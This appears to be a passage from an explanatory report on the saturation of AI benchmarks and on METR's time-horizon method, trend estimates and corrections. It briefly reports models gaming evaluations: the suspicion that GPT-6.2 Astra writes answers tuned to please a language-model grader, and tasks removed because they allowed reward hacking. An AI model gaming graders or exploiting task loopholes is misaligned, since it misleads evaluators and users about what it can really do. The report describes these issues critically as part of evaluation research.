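Private tasks make contamination less likely, but outsiders can't check them. Zhu and colleagues chose open-source suites for their assessment, and OpenAI had to read individual tests to find the faults in SWE-bench Verified. Only the owner of a private suite may be able to do that. Tasks are also hard to keep secret, because testing a commercial model means sending them to the company that runs it. The ARC Prize Foundation accepts a small risk of leaks for that reason and keeps 55 of its games for a separate competition.

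Longer tasks help for a while because the best models still fail some of them. OSWorld 2.0 introduced such tasks for desktop work. SWE-bench Pro also had longer tasks, but like the old ones, they came from project histories and had the same kinds of faults.

Some newer suites try to score work that no simple program can check. In Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, each task has a detailed brief, and the answer must meet every requirement. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that a serious factual error, such as an invented citation, results in a zero on the main measure. OpenAI has experts write and grade the tasks in its GDPval test, which it admits takes a lot of resources. Using a language model as the grader is cheaper, but Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing answers that such a grader scores highly, whether or not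 a user would want them.

Agents' Last Exam has 122 multi-step professional tasks and gives partial credit. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points with an estimated cost per task about a twentieth as high, and that it beat the older GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points for under a third of the money. The comparison with Claude is not quite even, because Claude's score covers only 113 tasks (the leaderboard excluded nine in which a fallback model was used) and OpenAI ran Claude at its maximum setting but GPT-6.2 Astra one level lower. Mowshowitz thinks nobody had a reason to run Claude at maximum. If that is right, the reported cost gap is larger than most users would see. Reporting costs is useful, but a company can still choose settings that favor its own model.

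Coding tests have also multiplied. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin and so has a commercial interest in the field it is testing, now has a suite called FrontierCode. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of the larger Astra on version 2.0, at about a fifth of the cost. Epoch AI, which had found faults in OSWorld, has built its own coding suite, MirrorCode. Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, is now in its second version. It also has an offshoot for scientific work, Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, which OpenAI included in its results for GPT-6.2.

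Another change is to require repeated success. AA-AnalystAgent asks questions about real spreadsheets and reports. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly in all five attempts.

### Whether suites now wear out faster

The recent ARC-AGI scores in this table come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model. For OpenAI's models on ARC-AGI-3, that score is the adapter score.

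| Suite | Launch | Early score | Later score | What happened | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 20% (2020 contest) | 98.5% (2026) | Saturated by 2026; suspected contamination | ARC-AGI-2 |
| GAIA | November 2023 | 15% | 64.8%, public questions (2025) | Some answers are public | None announced by its authors |
| OSWorld | April 2024 | 12.24% | 83.5%, repaired version (June 2026) | Faulty tasks, repaired in 2025 | OSWorld 2.0 |
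| τ-bench (airline) | 2024 | 35% | Not comparable | Faulty scoring, reported July 2025 | τ²-bench |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 33.2% | 97.0% (September 2026) | OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026; strict tests, contamination | SWE-bench Pro |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% (2025 contest) | 95.8% (November 2026) | Saturated in 2026; suspected contamination | ARC-AGI-3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 2025 | 23.3% | 80.3% (eight months later) | OpenAI withdrew its support in July 2026; broken tasks | DeepSWE, in one index |
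| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.37% | 100% (November 2026) | Saturated with the adapter in September 2026 | Not yet released |

Successive versions of the same test wore out faster. Scores on SWE-bench Verified took 15 months to rise from 33% to 81%, while scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23% to 80% in eight. ARC-AGI-1 lasted more than five years, and the winner of the 2024 contest still scored only 53.5%. According to ARC Prize (2025), the best commercial model it had verified on ARC-AGI-2 had reached 37.6% by December 2025, nine months after the test's launch. Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2% the following June. ARC-AGI-3 lasted just over five months.

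This evidence covers only two families of tests, though, and some of the speed at which they wore out has other causes. SWE-bench Pro's scores include passes on broken tasks. ARC-AGI-3 would have lasted longer if the foundation had kept to its standard scaffold, on which the best score in November was still about 70%. Models can now help auditors find faulty tasks faster, so developers may abandon a suite that they would once have used for another year.

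Tests of computer use have lasted longer. Scores on OSWorld took 26 months to rise from 12% to 83.5%, and the best agents still complete only about a third of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0. This fits the idea that tests wear out fastest where developers can easily generate and check practice tasks, as they can with code and grid puzzles.

A test can also be saturated for the leading models and still be useful for others. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-3, while an updated version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8% and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.4%. The DeepSeek and Meta models scored 94.5% and 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1.

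## March 2025: measuring progress by the length of tasks

In October 2024 the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49% of SWE-bench Verified and 14.9% of OSWorld. Each score depends on how hard the suite's tasks are, so the two don't show how much better the model was at programming than at using a desktop. Scores also make it hard to compare models from different years. GPT-2, from 2019, would score about zero on any suite that challenges a 2025 model, and a 2025 model would score close to 100% on any suite that GPT-2 could attempt.

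In March 2025 METR proposed rating each task by how long it takes a person, and each model by the length of the tasks it can complete. This puts a three-second question and an eight-hour programming job on one scale, even if they come from different test suites. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), an early response to the work, describes human time as a "common currency" for very different tasks. The researcher Richard Ngo had suggested a similar scale in 2023, and Kwa and colleagues at METR turned the idea into a measurement.

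The original version of their paper covers models up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The revised version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), adds OpenAI's o3 and appeared at the NeurIPS conference that year. Some figures differ slightly between the two, and those below come from the original unless noted.

### The tasks

The first task set, TH1.0, has 170 tasks. Most of the longer ones come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), METR's suite of tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The full suite has 189 tasks, grouped by similarity into 78 families, according to *Think Fast* (2026). Kwa and colleagues used 97 of them, which take people from one minute to about 30 hours. METR designed most HCAST tasks to resemble useful work rather than to be as hard as possible, and keeps most of them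 private so that developers don't train on them.

Another seven tasks come from RE-Bench, the research-engineering suite in which people and agents worked under the same time limits. Each counts as eight hours long.

These two suites were too hard for the oldest models. GPT-3 solved none of the HCAST tasks, and GPT-3.5 solved 1%. METR therefore wrote 66 "software atomic actions" (SWAA), which are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. In one, the model has to pick which of four files most likely contains a password, and one of the files is called credentials.txt. In others, it has to fill in a missing word of code or do a simple sum. METR wrote all the SWAA tasks before any model attempted them, so it could not choose tasks that would produce a tidy trend.

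| Human time | Example task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script from a list of four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a tool for testing trading strategies about 30 times faster with custom graphics-chip code |

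The set has few tasks between 30 seconds and four minutes long, so estimates are less precise for models whose horizons fall in that range.

### Whose times count

METR recorded the screens and audio of the professionals who attempted the HCAST tasks to catch cheating. It paid them bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. METR employees did the SWAA tasks in a web app that stopped the clock when they answered. Researchers had to estimate the time for 21 HCAST tasks.

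METR rates each task by the geometric mean of people's completion times, which limits the effect of one slow person. If three people take 30, 60 and 240 minutes, the task's rating is about 76 minutes, whereas the ordinary mean would be 110. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicts the models' success better.

METR left failed attempts out of its estimates of how long tasks take people, partly because the pay scheme encouraged people to give up early and move to a task where they would earn more. Others failed because they lacked the right expertise. But on the longer tasks, more than half the attempts often failed, and the people who succeeded were probably faster than average. The ratings of long tasks are therefore probably too short, which would make agents look worse than they are. The ratings of short tasks may be too long, because in the recordings METR reviewed,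 people spent 25% to 75% of a 5-to-15-minute task reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

Kwa and colleagues also measured the time horizon of the people who attempted the tasks. Although METR paid them to work for up to eight hours per task, their 50% horizon was about an hour and a half. The researchers consider this artificially low because so many people gave up early, but it is still a reason for caution when comparing a model's horizon with what a person could do in the same time.

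### From runs to a success rate

Each agent attempted every task about eight times. Nearly all the models used the same basic scaffold, which let them run Python code and shell commands. OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview had different scaffolds because they struggled to use tools in the basic one.

Each run counts as a pass or a fail, with no credit for partial progress. On HCAST tasks with a numerical score, the agent has to reach the same target that METR set for people. On RE-Bench, it has to match the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

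METR also gives similar tasks less weight. In one family, for example, the agent has to make crossword puzzles of different sizes, and an agent that can make one can probably make others. Each task in a family of $n$ tasks gets a weight of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a family of nine counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

### The curve and the horizons

For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task:

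$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon and $b$ is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half. METR chooses the values of $h$ and $b$ that make the recorded passes and failures most likely. Until March 2026, it also included a penalty term by mistake, which pulled the estimates away from the best fit.

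The logarithm means that doubling a task's length from 10 to 20 minutes makes it harder by the same amount as doubling it from 10 to 20 hours. This is a simplification. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes.

The same curve gives the 80% horizon, $t_{80}$. Setting $p = 0.8$ and rearranging gives

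$$e^{-b(\log_2 h - \log_2 t_{80})} = \frac{1}{0.8} - 1 = \frac{1}{4}$$

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

$$b(\log_2 h - \log_2 t_{80}) = \ln 4, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t_{80} = h \cdot 2^{-\ln 4 / b}$$

The 80% horizon is therefore shorter than the 50% horizon by $\ln 4 / b$ doublings, or about $1.39/b$. METR writes the same formula with natural logarithms, so its published slopes equal $b/0.69$.

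METR's first figures for GPT-5 were 137 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The ratio is 5.48, or 2.45 doublings, so the slope is $1.386/2.45 \approx 0.565$. Each time the length of a task doubles, the odds of success fall by a factor of about 1.8. With these two numbers, the formula predicts GPT-5's success at any length:

| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
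| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours | 39% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

GPT-5's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. If it had a constant chance of a fatal error for each minute a task takes a human, as the simple formula for long tasks assumes, its 80% horizon would be about 44 minutes. The measured horizon is 25 minutes, so GPT-5 fails more short tasks and completes more long ones than a constant error rate would predict.

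The formula would also put GPT-5's 99% horizon at about half a minute, but METR doesn't publish figures like this. Measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### The trend line and its uncertainty

Kwa and colleagues then plotted the leading models' horizons against their release dates and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. A straight line on that scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time.

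The researchers estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on random samples of the original data. Each sample draws task families at random, then tasks within those families, then runs of those tasks. The same item can be drawn several times, and others can be left out. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the resulting doubling times as the confidence interval.

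The method shows how much the result depends on which tasks are in the set. If a draw contains unusually easy tasks, every model's horizon rises together, so the trend line moves up but its slope barely changes. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the trend than in any single model's horizon.

### Results

Agents did much worse on tasks that take people longer. Models from early 2025 completed almost all tasks that take a person under four minutes and fewer than 10% of those that take more than about four hours. The logarithm of human time explained 83% of the variation across tasks in the models' average success rate.

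The time a task takes humans only partly explains how hard it is for models. Even after Kwa and colleagues allowed for length, models tended to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.40.

The table gives some of the horizons. The figures for GPT-2 and o3 come from the revised paper. The last column gives horizons calculated by the same method on SWE-bench Verified, using time estimates from OpenAI's reviewers.

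| Model | Released | 50% horizon, METR's tasks | 50% horizon, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | Not measured |
| GPT-4 (later version) | November 2023 | 9 minutes | 1 minute |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 18 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | October 2024 | 29 minutes | 17 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes | 51 minutes |
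| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes | Not measured |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes | Not measured |

On the fitted line, the time horizon doubles every 212 days, or about seven months, with a confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The revised paper gives 207 days. A rough check gives nearly the same answer: going from 2 seconds to 59 minutes takes almost 11 doublings, and six years divided by 11 is about 200 days. The 80% horizons were about a fifth as long but doubled at the same pace. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes.

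Progress seemed faster in 2024. A trend line fitted to that year's models alone gave a doubling time of 104 days in the original paper and 143 days in the revision. With so few models, Kwa and colleagues could not rule out noise, but in the revised paper o3 was significantly above the long-run trend. They thought reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks might explain the faster pace, either as a lasting change or as a one-time boost. In a note that METR published in January 2026, Kwa wrote that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper, or one doubling every three and a half months.

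To see what had improved, the researchers read 31 failed runs by GPT-4 and 32 by o1. In 12 of its runs, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did this in 2. Half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task early, often without checking the answer, though the tasks o1 failed were also harder.

If the long-run trend continued, agents would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. This date depends little on the exact measurements and much more on the doubling time. If every measured horizon were ten times too long, the date would be 3.3 doublings, or about two years, later. If the doubling time were twice as long, the date would be 4.8 years later, counting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes.

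### Checks on the trend

An exponential curve explained at least 96% of the variation in the horizons, while a straight line and a hyperbola (which reaches infinity at a fixed date) fitted poorly. Kwa and colleagues avoided more flexible curves because they had only 11 leading models. They also noted that a curve that later levels off looks exponential early on, so the data could not show whether or when growth would slow. A later outside reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found that four curve shapes fitted the data equally well but gave different forecasts.

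The trend also stayed roughly the same when Kwa and colleagues changed the task weights, removed RE-Bench, used only the fastest or the slowest person's time on each task, or added random errors to the times. But giving partial credit raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon from 59 minutes to nearly two hours. They think partial credit overstates what recent models can do, because averaging half marks on a set of tasks is easier than matching human performance on half of them.

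On SWE-bench Verified the horizon doubled about every 70 days, but the time estimates probably explain part of that speed. Reviewers estimated how long each task would take an engineer who already knew the code. METR's contractors didn't know it, which may be why they took up to 84 minutes on tasks the reviewers had put at under 15. Knowing the code saves proportionally more time on short tasks, so the estimates make weaker models look worse than they were and progress look faster.

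Kwa and colleagues also worried that their tasks were too tidy. They rated each HCAST and RE-Bench task on 16 signs of "messiness", such as unclear scoring, a changing environment, or mistakes the agent can't undo. The average task had 3.2 signs, and none had more than 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would have 9 to 15.

Each extra sign of messiness lowered the agents' success rate by about 8 percentage points, compared with what the task's length predicted. But according to the revised paper, success on tasks under an hour rose by 40 points between January 2023 and May 2025 for both the messier and the tidier half. This is decent evidence that moderate messiness doesn't slow the trend, but the suite has no tasks as messy as a research project, so it can't show whether the trend holds for that kind of work.

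Making a task messier can affect people and models differently. In one experiment, the task was to find a fact in a folder of research papers. When METR replaced the file names with meaningless ones and stopped naming the report that contained the answer, people's average time rose from 24 minutes to 53, but o1's success rate also rose, from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the report under the exact name in the question, which didn't match the text of the report, then gave up and guessed.

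The last check used a few real issues from METR's own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the code's maintainers did. The three models tested succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the maintainers' times would predict. One issue asked for simple comments in ten files. A maintainer did this in under five minutes and a contractor took 93 minutes, while the models failed in all of roughly 30 attempts.

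### What the number does not mean

METR explains that a two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can work on its own. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, because they write code quickly, often get it right without many revisions, and have less to look up. An agent with a two-hour horizon might therefore finish a task that takes a person two hours in well under an hour, while another might run all day without finishing it.

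A two-hour time horizon doesn't mean that the agent can do half of all two-hour work, because the tasks are mainly about software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The tasks also have clear goals that a program can check, and they don't require working with other people, though most jobs do.

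The horizon is also based on how long tasks take people new to a project, whom METR compares to new employees or freelancers. Someone who has maintained the code for years may need only a few minutes for a task the measure counts as an hour of work, as the contractors' results on METR's own code suggest.

METR also counts separable pieces of work as separate tasks. By its definition, 1,000 one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could solve them in parallel. In a long task, each step depends on earlier ones, as in debugging a complex system where each repair reveals another fault.

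A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This makes it less useful to run the agent again after a failure. If every task had a 50% chance of success, a second attempt would raise the chance of at least one success from 50% to 75%. With GPT-5's pattern, and assuming even odds on the mixed tasks, the chance would rise only to about 58%.

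## March 2025 to spring 2026: estimates of the doubling time

The longest 50% horizon METR had measured rose from about an hour in early 2025 to about 12 hours a year later. Published estimates of the doubling time range from 89 to 212 days, which means horizons grow 3- to 17-fold each year. The estimates differ mainly because they cover different years, but METR also changed many of its tasks in January 2026 and corrected a mistake in its calculations that March.

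### From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6

Each model in the table had the longest horizon METR had measured up to that point. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals. The TH1.0 figures and most of the TH1.1 figures come from METR's note introducing the new task set. AIGazine, a news site, reported the first figure for Opus 4.6.

| Model | Released | TH1.0 | TH1.1, first version | TH1.1, corrected in March 2026 |
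|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes (28–94) | 60 minutes (32–106) | Small change |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes (48–165) | 121 minutes (74–201) | Small change |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours (1.1–4.7) | 3.6 hours (2.0–8.0) | About 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 hours (1.8–21) | 5.3 hours (2.8–12) | About 4.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Not measured | 14.5 hours (6–98) | 12 hours (5–66) |

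The TH1.0 figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 differ somewhat from those in METR's papers.

The estimate for Opus 4.6 is more than twice that for Opus 4.5, which came out less than three months earlier. Lee explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence of the upper limit of its ability. He thinks the model is clearly better than earlier ones but that nobody can say by how much. He also thinks the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artifact. David Rein of METR stressed at the time that the measurement is extremely noisy.

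The 80% horizon grew much less than the 50% horizon in late 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on TH1.0, compared with 25 minutes for GPT-5. Its 50% horizon was twice as long as GPT-5's. Kwa and colleagues originally found that the two horizons grew at the same pace, and METR still describes their long-run trends as very similar. Two models are too few to overturn that finding, but a doubling time for the 50% horizon may not apply to work that needs higher reliability.

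### The new task set of January 2026

To make TH1.1, METR added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15 and revised 53, which took the suite from 170 tasks to 228. The new tasks had passed quality checks only after the original paper. Most of the removed or revised tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring programs or loopholes that allowed reward hacking.

TH1.1 has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14 in TH1.0, which made the estimates for the best models more precise. The upper end of Opus 4.5's interval was 4.4 times its estimated horizon on TH1.0 and 2.3 times on TH1.1. But METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest, and the interval doesn't account for errors in those estimates.

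METR also switched from Vivaria, its own software for running the tests, to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute. It ran five models on the old tasks in both systems. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes in Vivaria and 6.0 in Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect. The difference in task scores was statistically significant only for GPT-4o and o3, which both scored higher in Vivaria. On the new tasks, the three models METR compared had almost the same horizons in both systems. METR therefore attributes most of the changes between TH1.0 and TH1.1 to the change in tasks and to random variation between runs.

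The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of old models and raised those of recent ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. As a result, the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which means about a quarter more doublings per year. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so TH1.1 measures a slightly different quantity from TH1.0.

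A comparison between two models' time horizons is only valid if both values come from the same version of the task set. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 came out 109 days apart, and the doubling time between them is 102 days if both horizons come from TH1.0 and 188 days if both come from TH1.1. Combining GPT-5's horizon from a 2025 article with Opus 4.5's from the January update would give 90 days, which is shorter than either version gives. A chart that combines the original 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 with corrected values for earlier models has the same problem.

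### The error corrected in March 2026

Until 3 March 2026, METR's software subtracted a penalty for steep slopes when it fitted each model's curve. In simplified form, it maximised

$$10 \times (\text{fit to the data}) - b^2$$

where $b$ is the slope. Statisticians call this regularisation and often use it on purpose to stop a model from fitting noise. Here it was a mistake, and it made every curve too shallow.

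A curve that is too shallow raises a strong model's 50% horizon. Such a model passes most of the suite, so the data determine the upper part of its curve well, but its 50% point lies at longer task lengths, where there are few tasks. Suppose a model succeeds 80% of the time on one-hour tasks. By the formula for the 80% horizon, its 50% horizon is 5.5 hours with a slope of 0.565 and 6.8 hours, about a quarter longer, with a slope of 0.5.

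The effect is reversed for weak models. They fail most tasks, so the data determine the lower part of the curve, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a shorter task length. METR found that the correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed those of older models less. The correction generally raised 80% horizons.

METR added Opus 4.6 to its public chart on 20 February with an estimated horizon of about 14.5 hours and an interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours. Eleven days later, the correction reduced the estimate by about 17%, to 11 hours 59 minutes. The new interval, from 5 to 66 hours, still includes the old estimate. Other defensible ways of fitting the curve mostly reduce the figure further.

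### Starting dates

If horizons double every $d$ days, they grow by a factor of $2^{365/d}$ each year. For example, a doubling time of 207 days gives 1.76 doublings a year, and $2^{1.76} \approx 3.4$. The last column of this table shows the horizon expected by the end of 2026, starting from five hours in late November 2025, which is roughly the horizon of Opus 4.5.

| Models included | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
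|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to April 2025 (revised paper) | TH1.0 | 207 days | 3.4 times | 19 hours |
| 2019 to November 2025 | TH1.1, with TH1.0 before 2023 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 21 hours |
| Since 2023 | TH1.0 | 165 days | 4.6 times | 27 hours |
| Since 2023 | TH1.1 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 42 hours |
| Since 2024 | TH1.0 | 109 days | 10 times | 64 hours |
| Since 2024 | TH1.1 | 89 days | 17 times | 114 hours |

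The first row comes from the revised version of METR's paper, and the others come from METR's January 2026 note. An essay from early 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, extended the long-run trend in the same way and got a little under 20 hours. It forecast 24 hours because the recent pace might have been faster.

The estimated doubling time depends heavily on the starting date because progress was slow for more than a year after GPT-4. On TH1.1, the first GPT-4, from March 2023, has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and GPT-4o, from May 2024, has about 5 minutes, which is half a doubling in 14 months. Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes within the next year and a half. A line from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 gives a doubling time of about 151 days, while a line from GPT-4o to Opus 4.5 gives about 93. METR fits its lines to all the leading models, not just two, but the slow period has the same effect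 on its estimates.

A trend line that starts in 2024 probably best describes how fast horizons grew in 2024 and 2025. It is a weaker basis for prediction because it rests on few models and starts right where growth picked up. METR gives no confidence interval for it. The interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, or growth of 5 to 11 times a year. On TH1.0, the intervals for the full series (162 to 223 days) and for the years since 2023 (129 to 211 days) overlap substantially, so the older TH1.0 data alone would not have settled whether the pace had changed.

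The January estimates also contain the penalty error, which made growth look slightly too fast by raising the horizons of strong models and lowering those of weak ones. Even cutting Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20% would remove only about a third of a doubling out of six, lengthening the doubling time from 93 days to 99. Other changes to the method have also had little effect on the estimated pace. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human task times and found that the doubling times changed by less than 10%, although the horizons themselves were less stable.

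### Horizons in other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks, including maths contests, science questions, computer use and driving. METR relied almost entirely on published scores and looked for the horizon that would produce each score, given how long the tasks take people. When only an overall score was available, it assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own tasks.

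In OSWorld, for example, a typical task takes a person two minutes, but people succeed only 72% of the time, so METR divides the two minutes by the success rate and counts the task as about 2.8 minutes long. If every task were that long, an agent that scored 60% would have a horizon of about 4.4 minutes. If the true slope were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the same score would give a horizon of 7 minutes. Horizons estimated from overall scores are therefore rough, especially when they are far from the length of the benchmark's tasks.

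| Field | 50% horizon in the first half of 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, maths contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use (OSWorld, WebArena) | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar, but about two years behind |
| Tesla's driver-assistance system | Not comparable | About 20 months |

A doubling time of two months means 64-fold growth in a year, six months means 4-fold, and 20 months means about 1.5-fold. METR found no field where growth was clearly slower than exponential.

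Some of the human times behind these results are informal. Thomas Kwa, who did much of the work, timed himself on maths problems and got 24 of 28 right. For programming contests he used his typical times from preparing for job interviews, which were 8 minutes for easy problems, 20 for medium and 40 for hard. The driving estimate comes from a website that collects Tesla owners' reports of how far their cars went before the driver had to take over. METR converted these distances to times by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. METR notes that Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla but doesn't publish the data needed for an estimate.

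METR gave no time horizon for video questions because the method failed on them. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would put the model's 50% horizon at over 1,000 minutes, but that number would mean little, since a longer video doesn't necessarily take more steps to understand and a person can skip through it.

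The study makes it unlikely that fast growth is peculiar to METR's own tasks, but it is weaker evidence about work in general. METR warns that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, so developers can easily train on similar tasks. It also warns that researchers may tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect quick progress. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, involve skills that these benchmarks hardly test.

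The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has estimated time horizons for cybersecurity tasks. It first estimated that they doubled about every 8 months, or grew 2.8-fold a year. It later revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. METR's suite also includes cybersecurity tasks, so the institute's result is useful mainly as a check by a separate team.

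### Why the pace rose and whether it can last

Progress probably did speed up, but some of the apparent acceleration comes from the new tasks, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89 for the same models. Even 109 days is much shorter than the long-run doubling time. Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its index of many benchmarks grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before.

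Reinforcement learning is the most common explanation for the faster pace. The timing fits, because OpenAI released its first reasoning models in late 2024. METR's tasks also have the automatic scoring that this training needs. If this explanation is right, the speedup may not extend to work that is hard to check.

Another possible explanation is that newer models use more computation while they work. METR gives each model enough computation on its tasks for performance to level off, so a newer model that can make good use of millions of tokens is given that many. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that this extra computation drove much of the recent progress, and he expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027.

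Both inputs started small and grew much faster than total computing power, which can't continue indefinitely. Suppose reinforcement learning accounts for 10% of the computation used to train a model. If that amount grows tenfold a year while the total grows fourfold, its share reaches 25% after one year, 62% after two and 100% during the third. After that, it can grow only as fast as the total. On this argument, the doubling time would drift back towards seven months, but the earlier gains would remain. After two years of doubling every three and a half months instead of every seven, horizons would be about 11 times longer than on the old trend.

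The numbers in that example are invented, and the date of a slowdown depends heavily on them. Developers don't usually publish how much computation they spend on reinforcement learning. METR had seen no sign of slowing in its own data, though that doesn't rule out a later slowdown.

The argument also assumes that nothing else will speed up research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks and found that the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration and attributed most of it to AI use in research. Total computation can grow at a steady rate while a company moves more of it into reinforcement learning, so this finding alone doesn't rule out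 the earlier explanation.

The result comes from one company and is based on an index of benchmark scores, not on time horizons. Outsiders also can't fully check it. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

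Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed without running into a shortage of computing power for experiments. He takes this as evidence against the view that such a shortage must hold research back from the start, but still finds it plausible that one will do so later. He also thinks some of the speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than from more research effort.

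METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, describes the new TH1.1 suite as nearly saturated only weeks after its release. The suite would therefore soon be unable to show whether the pace was holding.

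## Mid to late 2026: models beyond the range of the tests

A suite can measure a model's time horizon only if some of its tasks are too long for the model. By the spring of 2026, TH1.1 had few tasks left that were too long for the best models, and in November METR replaced it with a set of longer tasks.

| Model | Date of estimate | Task set | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 (corrected) | TH1.1 | 12 hours (5–66) |
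| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | May 2026 | TH1.1 | At least 16 hours (8.5–55) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | TH1.1 | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | TH2 | About a working week |

Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays the figure for GPT-6 Astra from the news site The Information.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the 16-hour limit

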